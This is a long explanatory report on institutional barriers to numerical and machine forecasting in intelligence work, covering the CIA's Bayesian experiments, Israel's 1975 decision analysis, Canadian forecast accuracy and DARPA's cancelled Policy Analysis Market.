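# Institutional barriers to using machine forecasts in national security decisions

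## How intelligence agencies make forecasts and how forecasts are scored

Governments rely on intelligence agencies to judge what other states, armies and movements will do. Analysts usually give those judgments in words, for example by calling an attack "likely" or a coup "unlikely". Since the 1970s, intelligence and defence bodies in several countries have also tried methods that produce a number. Some asked analysts for percentages. Others pooled many people's judgments into a crowd forecast, a single probability computed through a market or a poll. Still others used machine forecasts, which are probabilities produced by a statistical model or an AI system rather than a person. Several of these methods proved accurate, yet officials cancelled most of them, let them lapse or seldom cited the results. To judge whether this was a mistake or the agencies had good reasons, readers need to know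 how an ordinary forecast reaches a president and what "accurate" means.

### From the analyst to the president

Analysts turn raw reports, such as an intercepted call or an agent's message, into finished intelligence, which is analysis that an agency has reviewed and issued to officials. The best-known American example is the President's Daily Brief (PDB), a secret digest for the president and a few advisers. According to the government page *What is the PDB?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, assembles and delivers it with contributions from the CIA and others. Beth Sanner, who once ran the PDB, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that CIA analysts write most of it.

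*First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a monograph for the CIA, outlines how the Brief was produced in about 1995, when it was still wholly a CIA product. Early on the day before delivery, the staff met the briefers who had just returned from that morning's round and asked what the readers had wanted to know. They chose topics based on those interests, new material from secret sources and the stories in the main newspapers. Offices around the agency drafted the items during the day. By 8 p.m. a draft was ready for the CIA's head of analysis and its director, and was sent to their homes by secure fax if necessary. Editing went on through the night, and from about 6 a.m. briefers carried the finished copies by hand to the readers. To get a number from an outside forecasting tool into the Brief, someone would have had to find an author and a slot for it within that day.

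Review also means settling disagreements between analysts. The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief* recommends leaving room in the text for dissent that colleagues cannot resolve. Sanner wanted her staff to ask the government's senior regional and subject experts whether a dissent was valid and whether a new item was consistent with the conclusions of earlier ones. Few people read the Brief. Treverton found that George H. W. Bush let about six senior officials see it, and that the number rose to nearly two dozen under Bill Clinton. Sanner gave roughly the same number in 2025.

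National Intelligence Estimates address larger questions and give the agencies' joint view. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw them in the 1950s, described how they were produced in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A central office wrote a draft from the agencies' contributions, about twenty specialists reworked it, and the board approved a near-final text. A committee of agency representatives, chaired by the director of central intelligence, then revised it once more.

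Today the National Intelligence Council does the joint work, and its position is unsettled. In May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, was moving the Council and the Daily Brief's staff from the CIA into ODNI buildings, PBS reported. Jay Clayton, who took over in August 2026, wants ODNI to return to its traditional coordinating role, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which relays a New York Times report. In November, Intelligence Online reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend the Council analysts (*Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine*, 2026). A forecasting service needs an office responsible for it, and the Council, an obvious candidate, is struggling to find staff.

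The policymakers who read intelligence forecasts have their own views. Treverton quotes an interview in which Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, said that leaders more or less fully accept facts from intelligence, trust interpretation a little less, and often treat predictions as one opinion among others. Scowcroft was describing predictions made by the government's own experts and backed by the agencies' full authority.

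### Words for odds

In March 1951 an estimate warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

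Kent's remedy was a short table that tied words to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with its own margin. He cut his original eleven grades to five because the evidence could not support finer distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. He kept the word "possible", without modifiers, for events that analysts could not rule out but had no basis for assigning odds to.

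Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others argued against it. Kent called these opponents "poets", and himself and his allies "mathematicians". One poet replied that Kent was giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded a stronger objection, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer fixes it. He also had no way to stop a director from inserting his own phrase at the last meeting. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time. A survey by his contemporary David Wark, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supported each side. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

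American agencies now have the official scale that Kent could not get, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The amendments since 2015 concern an ombuds office and annual training. The scale in the amended text is as follows.

| Probability | Term | Accepted equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
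| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must choose their words for likelihood from this scale, and the percentages seem to be there to show what the words mean. They must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Under the directive, analysts may not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

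The directive's scale would have prevented the confusion of 1951, but it loses information. Analysts who estimate a 57% chance and a 79% chance both write "likely", while one who estimates 81% must use a different term. The bands are also only conventions. Kent's "probable" ran from 63% to 87%, and the directive's runs from 55% to 80%. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) therefore advised agencies to state explicit percentages. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) takes a milder position, presenting forecasting as a supplement to the existing standards.

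The directive requires every agency to review its products against nine tradecraft standards, including accuracy. But it has no rule for calculating accuracy, so an agency could fully comply and never learn how often the events it called "likely" happened. In August 2025, ODNI accused the Council's long-range forecasting group of violating tradecraft standards to serve a political agenda in a draft of its *Global Trends* report. A forecasting group can't answer such a charge with a record of accuracy when its forecasts reach decades ahead.

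### Four ways to get a number

A probability forecast can be scored only if its question has a deadline and a clear test for the answer. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of over a hundred books and articles for the think tank fp21, gives the example of whether more than 100,000 people would die in the Russo-Ukrainian war in 2024. This requirement is a constraint because officials tend to ask questions like "What is going to happen in the war?", which are too open-ended to score.

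In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays $1 if a ceasefire holds until 30 June trades at 63 cents, the market's probability that it will hold is 63%. The market needs traders who disagree, a reward in real or play money, and someone to write and settle the contracts. From 2010, US government staff and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market.

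In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The simplest formula is the average, so forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% combine to 70%. Better formulas give more weight to people with good records, so organisers need participants who return, update their answers and build up a history. fp21's review found that markets and other ways of pooling human judgment perform about equally well. The Good Judgment Project, a university team in a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2011, relied mainly on polls. In a forecasting tournament, people, teams or programs answer the same questions and organisers rank them by accuracy. A superforecaster is someone selected for a top record in such a tournament.

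A statistical model forecasts from historical data, without using opinions about the event in question. Its builders choose an outcome, such as the onset of civil war, and collect data from many countries and years on that outcome and on factors that might precede it, such as type of government, income and recent fighting. They fit an equation to the past data, then enter this year's values to get a probability for next year. The method fails where data are missing or bad. In one US competition, fp21 notes, poor data on some topics led to extreme and useless predictions. A model of civil war also can't be used to forecast whether a particular minister will resign.

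An AI forecaster can answer that question. It is a language model, usually with search tools and a set procedure, that gives probabilities for stated questions. It needs a precisely worded question, recent news (because its training stops at some date) and instructions for turning what it reads into a probability. Builders often model the procedure on superforecasters, who look up how often similar events happen and then adjust for the case. The AI forecaster gives fluent reasons for its answer, but an agency can't tell from them whether the probability is reliable.

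### Scoring a forecast

President Bush once read a CIA forecast that Daniel Ortega would win Nicaragua's election, bet the briefer an ice cream cone that it was wrong, and collected the next day. One forecast is too little evidence to judge a forecaster by. The usual measure of accuracy over many forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The example below uses three invented questions and two invented forecasters, one bold and one cautious.

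| Question, by 30 June | Outcome | Bold | Squared gap | Cautious | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ceasefire hold? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Does the government fall? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Does the army test a missile? | No (0) | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.277** | | **0.180** |

The bold forecaster was closer on two questions out of three and still lost, because squaring makes a confident miss very expensive. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten him. But had the army tested its missile, he would have scored 0.01 against the cautious forecaster's 0.113. One event reverses the ranking, which is why serious comparisons need a great many questions. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score.)

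The squaring also makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and states *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and writes 70% expects a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30.

A single score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. With perfect calibration, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose two forecasters are asked about 100 possible coups, of which 20 happen. The first answers 20% every time, which gives him perfect calibration, no discrimination and a score of 0.16. The second also scores 0.16,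 by answering 60% for each of the 20 coups that happen and 40% for each of the 80 that don't. She separates the cases perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since her 60% events always happen and her 40% events never do.

Her forecasts are far more useful for warning, and the numbers are easy to correct once someone notices the pattern. Scores can mislead even more when events are rare. If one country in a hundred has a coup each year, forecasting 1% for every country earns a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't show which countries are at greater risk. Anyone assessing a claim that a tool is accurate therefore needs to know which simple rule it outperformed and on which events.

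### Four meanings of "adoption"

Claims that an agency adopted a forecasting tool, or failed to, are often just as loose. Adoption can mean that someone built the tool, that an office runs it as a regular service, that analysts cite its forecasts in finished intelligence, or that a forecast changed an official's decision. A tool can reach one of these stages without reaching the next. To become a regular service, it usually needs a transition partner, which is an office that agrees to fund and run what a research project has produced.

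Most of the available evidence concerns building and running programmes. Ciocca and colleagues list fourteen American programmes that began between 1994 and 2021, and give a shutdown year for eleven. These dates don't show whether a programme succeeded, because a research contract may have ended as planned, and a platform may have run for years without contributing to the Daily Brief. Citations in the Brief would be better evidence, but most Briefs, even old ones, remain classified.

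Effects on decisions are even harder to see. It is not always clear whether the president has read the President's Daily Brief. FAS's *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* describes a 1970 memorandum to Henry Kissinger in which Andrew Marshall reported a widely shared suspicion that the president never read it. Politico counted only 12 sessions at which Donald Trump heard the Brief in roughly the first hundred days of his second term, though the White House replied that his advisers kept him informed. Much of the Brief's influence also comes through conversations that leave no public record. On the Saturday before the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, the last item in the Brief gave the CIA's view that an attempt was very likely. Bush asked his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, whether to take it seriously. Gates said yes and explained why. In the recollection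 that Treverton quotes, Gates counts this as good warning, but he names no decision that changed because of it.

Even complete records would not show what would have happened without the forecast. An official who acts after reading "80%" might have acted anyway because of a phone call or a newspaper report. A useful forecast can also score badly. If a warning that an attack is 80% likely leads a government to deter it, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome is 0.64.

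## Numerical probabilities in the CIA, Israel and Canada

In the summer of 1967, three years after Sherman Kent published his table matching words to odds, his colleagues in the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence built a mathematical model to calculate odds by working out how far new evidence should shift an analyst's opinion. *A Theorem for Prediction* (Zlotnick, 1967) explained the model in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal.

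### How the calculation works

The model applies Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. If an analyst thinks a particular troop movement is twice as likely before an invasion as at other times, the ratio is 2 and the odds of invasion double.

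Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), gives a simplified example from the agency's work on the Middle East. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days at 10%. Then the Israeli finance minister remarks on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark 99% likely if an offensive is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. The revised probability is

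(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.099 / 0.819 ≈ 0.12.

So the remark moves the estimate from 10% to 12%, which seems about right for a minister complaining on the radio. But eleven independent items of the same weight would raise it past 50%. The method is attractive because an analyst who dismisses each small item may never notice that they add up. It is also dangerous, because if all eleven items repeat one speech, the formula counts the same evidence eleven times.

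The case for the method came largely from psychology. Researchers at the University of Michigan had students read an invented series of events and judge how strongly each one pointed to war or peace. When these judgments together implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, the students typically gave overall odds of 2 to 1. When they implied 19 to 1 for peace, the students gave about 6 to 1. In both cases, the students greatly underestimated the combined weight of the evidence. In the CIA's model, a machine combined the analysts' judgments. After giving a starting estimate, analysts judged only how well each new item fitted each hypothesis, rather than whether war was coming, so they had less reason to defend what they had said the month before.

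### Cuba replayed and China live

The first completed test covered the months before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967, the testers used evidence from 1962 to estimate whether the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. They set the odds in January 1962 at 10 to 1 against, then gave each item of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. Signs of friction between Castro and Moscow made a shipment slightly less likely, at 1 to 1.2. A second-hand report that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases made it more likely, at 1.5 to 1, but had a reliability of only 0.5. For reports that might be pure invention, the model raised the ratio to the power of the reliability rating, which reduces 1.5 to about 1.22. The odds had moved to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October.

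The model would have supported the official estimate of September 1962, while showing that the odds were shifting fast. But the testers already knew the outcome, and their result depends heavily on the starting guess. All the evidence together multiplied the odds by ten, so if they had started at 100 to 1 against, they would still have been at 10 to 1 against in October. That starting guess was defensible for a government that had never sent strategic missiles abroad. Zlotnick recognized that the many reports described only a few distinct events, too few to outweigh the starting guess. He thought an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had moved the odds.

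*The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) describes a test in which analysts made forecasts before the outcome was known, so hindsight could not affect their estimates. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the probability of an attack, and their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Every week in September, they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced it. The organisers merged the lists, and each analyst judged how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. The organisers used those judgments to calculate a Bayesian estimate to compare with the intuitive one.

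No attack came, so the lower estimates were better. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate had always been lower than the intuitive one. The exception was the analyst who had started at 85%, whose Bayesian estimates were always higher.

This is weak evidence of accuracy, because any procedure that pushed the numbers down would have won. Zlotnick later explained in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) why live tests tend to disappoint. The status quo usually continues, and warning is meant to catch the rare occasions when it doesn't, so a fair trial would need many tests to include a few surprises.

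Fisk's more modest claim was that the method gave the agency a kind of accounting system. Before the experiment, analysts would accuse one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The experiment left a record showing, for instance, that one analyst had treated Soviet premier Kosygin's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war. With that record, a manager could at least ask both analysts for their reasons.

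Bayes' rule left other problems unsolved. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to give such a warning if missiles were coming, so an analyst applying the rule mechanically would raise the odds of a shipment. But Kennedy hoped to deter the shipment, which is a reason to lower them. Evidence can also become outdated, since a government that gave honest assurances in January may have changed its mind by June. And analysts who found the missile hypothesis absurd disbelieved the Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles, dismissing reports that might have changed their minds. Zlotnick noted that conventional analysis has all these problems too, but he conceded that much of the difficulty in intelligence lies in judging single items correctly, which Bayes' rule doesn't help analysts do.

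### From experiment to regular report

In 1973 William Colby, as CIA director, ordered experiments with new methods of political analysis and specifically suggested the Bayesian method. Heuer (1978), who headed the CIA's methods division when he wrote *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, recalls that country specialists usually greeted such proposals with anything from scepticism to hostility. Word that the director liked the work helped to win their cooperation. Most of the specialists said afterwards that the projects had been interesting and worthwhile.

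There was also some demand at the White House. Henry Kissinger saw top-level policy as making complicated bets, and told his aide Andrew Marshall that he wanted intelligence to supply the odds. According to Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), Marshall commissioned three trial papers with numerical probabilities, including one on war in Cyprus and one on the Panama Canal treaty. Kissinger wrote comments in the margins of all three and found them interesting, "though still in very elementary style".

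The CIA's Office of Political Research later produced three series of Bayesian reports, on a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and an Arab-Israeli war. The Middle East series ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. At the start of each round, the analysts submitted every item of evidence they thought relevant, each described in a sentence or two. A coordinator merged the items and returned the full list the same day. By the next day each analyst, working alone, had assigned probabilities to the items under four hypotheses, such as "no major hostilities are planned within 30 days". Maps and printing took two more days. Readers received a chart of the probabilities, the range of disagreement and the evidence, with only a paragraph or two of text.

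Schweitzer reports that readers liked the result, but says this may have been due more to the brevity of the charts than to the validity of the estimates. The reports had correctly forecast only non-events, and he accepted that nobody could know their predictive value until a war broke out during a series. In his experience, the Bayesian figures moved towards "no war" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. He judged the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis, since each report was at least three days old when it was delivered.

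Schweitzer observed that when the early reports identified each analyst's trend line, a few analysts skewed their numbers because they disliked where the calculation was heading. His office made the Bayesian lines anonymous and added a separate chart of personal hunches, where analysts could put their names to strong opinions. Analysts enjoyed the visibility, and the changes almost entirely ended the manipulation.

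Nobody seems to have abolished the method, but its use stayed limited. Heuer's division distributed its reports in hundreds of copies, yet he called such work a very small part of the agency's political research and expected it to remain so. Participants in a 1976 CIA brainstorming session complained that many new methods were "showpieces" that went unused. A 1980 review, which Marchio quotes, found little use of quantitative statistical methods anywhere in the CIA. The reviewers blamed the emphasis on current reporting, at least in political analysis, and observed that no one was responsible for developing methods.

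In January 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing percentages beside the judgments in some of its reports, without using a formula to produce them. It then surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, but most of them favoured the numbers, and in July the agency extended them to all major judgments in one of its main series. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years more. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, found no definitive explanation for why it ended, but gave great weight to the departure of its supporters. The deputy secretary of defense who had pressed for precision left in January 1977, and the DIA director who supported him left seven months later. An analyst who had written the reports told Marchio that the percentages did not always work well, partly because the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgments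 were right.

### A minister's request in Israel

In Israel the request came from the foreign minister, Yigal Allon. The country's intelligence services had failed to foresee the war of October 1973, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died. Early in 1975 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, was shuttling between Egypt and Israel seeking an agreement, and he passed on the CIA's judgment that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Israeli military intelligence broadly agreed, but Allon was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

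He got it from Zvi Lanir, who ran the foreign ministry's new research centre, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist at the Hebrew University who later won a Nobel Prize. They wrote their own account three decades later, in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006). It contains at least one mistake, naming Golda Meir as the country's leader when Yitzhak Rabin had already replaced her.

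Lanir and Allon settled on five possible outcomes for the talks. One was success, and the other four were failures for which Washington blamed either Egypt's demands for itself, Egypt's demands on behalf of other Arab states, Israeli rigidity, or nobody. The team then chose 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, including expulsion from the United Nations, the loss of Iranian oil, a change of regime in Jordan and all-out war with Syria. They defined each event precisely enough that a clairvoyant could say whether it would happen by the end of 1975.

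Nineteen people supplied the probabilities: foreign ministry analysts, academics, and mid-level ministry staff who did not work on the issue. Graduate students trained by Kahneman conducted all the interviews within two working days, averaging three hours each. To help people find a number, the interviewers described a wheel of fortune and asked whether they would rather bet on the event or on the pointer landing in the winning region. Respondents also had to explain their reasons. The researchers were surprised that the analysts with access to secret intelligence did not differ systematically from the others, though with nineteen people only a large difference would have been detectable.

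The report was ready three or four days later and was less than 2,000 words long. It listed twelve events whose probability did not depend on the talks, seven that depended on whether the talks succeeded, and three that also depended on how they failed. The main danger if the talks failed was a higher chance of war, although the respondents did not think war very likely even then.

Allon and the ministry's director-general were generally indifferent to the figures. The director-general looked at how failed talks would affect the chance of war with Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman were understandably shocked, since a tenth of the 1973 death toll is 230 soldiers. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he found unusual help in a few judgments and arguments that surprised him and made him think harder.

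Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis, the discipline of choosing by explicit probabilities and values, because the readers clearly did not care about the numbers. Lanir worried more about the people who produced them, because he had seen them struggle to estimate how likely one thing was given another. Both still liked the short format, which let a minister quickly see where the experts disagreed with him.

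When they reread the report decades later, they found Lanir's worry justified. The probabilities were implausibly close to 50%. Worse, the respondents seemed to have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. When asked how likely a change of regime in Jordan was if the talks failed, they had apparently considered only whether the failure would directly cause one, and said the talks made no difference. But failure made war more likely, and war would destabilize fragile regimes.

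The authors call this flaw profound, and logically it is, but its practical effect is less clear. Suppose, with invented figures, that failure raises the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and that war raises the chance of the regime falling from 10% to 30%. The overall chance that the regime falls then rises only from 12% to 14%. A two-point error hardly matters when the numbers were already too crude to take literally. That crudeness is also the best defence of the director-general, who may have been wrong about what a ten-point rise in the risk of war means but had little reason to trust that figure.

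### The Canadian record

Neither the CIA's reports nor Allon's produced a score. A Canadian unit did much better at this because its managers made numerical probabilities part of ordinary work. The unit was a division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, and Alan Barnes, the division's former director, published the results in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014).

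They calculated Brier scores for 1,514 forecasts from the division's intelligence reports. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Few of the forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, the least informative range.

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident forecaster might give a 75% probability to events that happen 90% of the time. The analysts distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't well enough to justify probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, and Mandel and Barnes removed much of the error by adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. This suggests they were cautious about being wrong in front of important readers, although the Michigan students were just as underconfident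 with nothing at stake.

This is the best evidence of the three cases, because the forecasts were numerous and came from analysts doing their normal jobs. But the analysts forecast whatever their reports happened to cover, so the score depends partly on how many easy questions came up. One of the two authors had also run the unit he was assessing. Barnes later argued more generally for numeric probabilities in *Making Intelligence Analysis More Intelligent*, which Marchio places among the studies that advocate them.

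### Who ordered the numbers and who answered for them

The CIA's director started the agency's Bayesian reports, which went to hundreds of readers. Allon ordered his report himself, and it went to him and his director-general. In Canada, the analysts' own managers gave the order. A powerful patron can overcome resistance quickly, as Colby did, but the percentages at the DIA faded after their patrons left. Line managers can make numerical probabilities a routine part of writing a report, and after a few years there are forecasts to score. But managers also leave, and a good accuracy record does not show whether the Canadian requirement continued after the people who imposed it had gone.

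The arrangements also differed in who could be blamed for a bad forecast. Allon received averages from nineteen people, so no individual could be blamed. The CIA left analysts' names off the Bayesian charts because exposure had tempted some of them to cheat. The Canadian forecasts could be sorted at least by the analysts' seniority, which let Mandel and Barnes compare senior and junior analysts. Showing names without scoring the forecasts may be the worst combination, because the CIA analysts who bent their trend lines had an opinion to protect in front of their colleagues and faced no penalty for bending them.

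## The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, cancelled in 2003

The CIA, the Israeli foreign ministry and the Canadian unit all took their numbers from small groups of people they had chosen. In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, began funding a way to get forecasts from anyone willing to bet on them. The result was the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), a prediction market on the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it before it opened, on 29 July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it.

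### What DARPA funded

The research began in 2000, when Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to look into prediction markets. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* is an account of the project by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market. DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001, and by December two firms had won small-business grants under a programme later called FutureMAP (Futures Markets Applied to Prediction). Neoteric Technologies worked with professors from the University of Iowa, which had run a market on presidential elections since 1988. Net Exchange, a San Diego company founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard, designed the Policy Analysis Market with Hanson and David Porter.

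Net Exchange first wanted to forecast instability around the world, but it cut the plan to eight countries because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price to judge what had happened in each one. The eight were Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would predict military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also predict American GDP, world trade, US military casualties, Western casualties from terrorism and a few other events that the team had not yet chosen. That made about a hundred basic markets.

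The designers had considered running the market inside the government, but they opened it to the public because conditional payments between agencies raised legal problems and no single agency was strongly interested in working with them. PAM therefore had a sponsor but no agency to take it over, even before senators learned of it.

### Pricing one event given another

The designers cared most about combinations of events. Hanson wanted traders to estimate how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries, and how all of that would affect oil prices. Such estimates can be worked out from prices for combinations of events, but not from separate prices for each event.

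*DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the market's website that used two events, the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy and the survival of the Iraqi regime through the first month of a war. Each contract pays $1 if its combination of outcomes occurs. The prices are invented.

| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
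|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The overall chance of an overthrow in Jordan is 35%. The chance is 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% if the Iraqi regime survives the month and 0.05 / 0.50 = 10% if it falls. A war planner would learn from these prices that traders thought a long war was far more dangerous for Jordan's king than a short one.

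A trader could also bet on whether the king would be overthrown if the Iraqi regime survived, without betting on whether the regime would survive. She pays 30 cents for one contract on "overthrown and Iraqi regime survives" and another 30 cents for six-tenths of a contract on "Iraqi regime falls." If the regime survives, she gets $1 if the king is overthrown and nothing if he isn't. If the regime falls, she gets her 60 cents back.

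Such prices show which events tend to occur together, but a planner needs to know what effect a decision would have. If the United States would withdraw its troops from Saudi Arabia only when trouble was coming, traders would expect instability after a withdrawal even if the withdrawal reduced it. The market would at least have kept the probabilities consistent with one another, which Kahneman's respondents in 1975 had to do in their heads.

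The number of possible combinations of events grows faster than the number of traders. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then turned to an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for any combination and adjusts it after each trade, so that nobody has to wait for a trading partner. In laboratory experiments, six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker was the most accurate of the methods tested. But it loses money on average to better-informed traders, so the team set aside $50,000 for the losses and limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

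Those experiments are almost all the evidence there is about PAM itself. They suggest that the software could handle many prices at once. They don't show that people who knew about the Syrian army would trade for such small stakes, or that their prices would have predicted events better than the CIA's analysts did. DARPA's website nonetheless had a chart presenting markets as the best way to predict hostilities, ahead of analysts' reports. The support for this came from elections, film revenues and printer sales. Joyce Berg, one of the Iowa professors, expressed the doubt in IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003): "There has to be information to aggregate". Very few people know about a planned coup, far fewer than the number of voters who know something about an election.

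### 28 and 29 July 2003

By the summer of 2003, the team had scaled back its plans because its funding was uncertain. It intended to start on 1 September with a hundred testers, each given $100, and to admit the public in January. The website still showed a more ambitious timetable, which *DARPA's FutureMAP* (Wolf, 2003) reproduced. Registration would open on 1 August and trading on 1 October, with 1,000 traders at first and at least 10,000 by January. To register, people only had to accept the terms, choose a username and password, and deposit money, and DARPA would have no access to their identities.

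On Monday 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, held a news conference. The transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), shows them going through printouts of the website. A sample screen listed contracts on the overthrow of Jordan's king, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid", and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". Wyden said DARPA had spent $600,000 on PAM and the president was asking for $8 million over the next two years to continue FutureMAP. He also said he and Dorgan were relying on the website alone. He had asked for details earlier and received no reply.

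Both senators wrongly told reporters that losing traders, not the government, would pay the winners. DARPA's grant was to cover the market maker's losses, so the mistake made the programme look better.

Hanson maintains that the main accusation was false, because the team never planned to take bets on individual attacks. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had put the assassination and the missile attack in the faint background of the sample screen as colourful examples. But the senators had not made up their examples. In May, DARPA had sent Congress a report that used a bioweapons attack on Israel to explain FutureMAP, and Dorgan repeated that example in the Senate later on Monday, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record as *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003). On Tuesday he added, correctly, that people could have bet on how many American soldiers would die, since the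 designers' own list included US military casualties.

Dorgan said the Pentagon took the sample page down within a couple of hours of the press conference (Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* on Tuesday. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held up charts of the website and read the sample price for the king's overthrow, 23 cents (Congressional Record's *Trading in Death*, 2003).

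That morning Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had learned of the market from the newspaper on his way to the hearing and that it would end (The Washington Times, 2003). He shared the senators' shock, but he also called DARPA "brilliantly imaginative in places where we want them to be imaginative". Senator Barbara Boxer objected to making light of the market. She found "something very sick about it" and wanted to end the careers of whoever had thought of it, according to *DARPA terrorism futures market shut down after criticism* (Gregson, 2003). Hanson says nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offensive parts.

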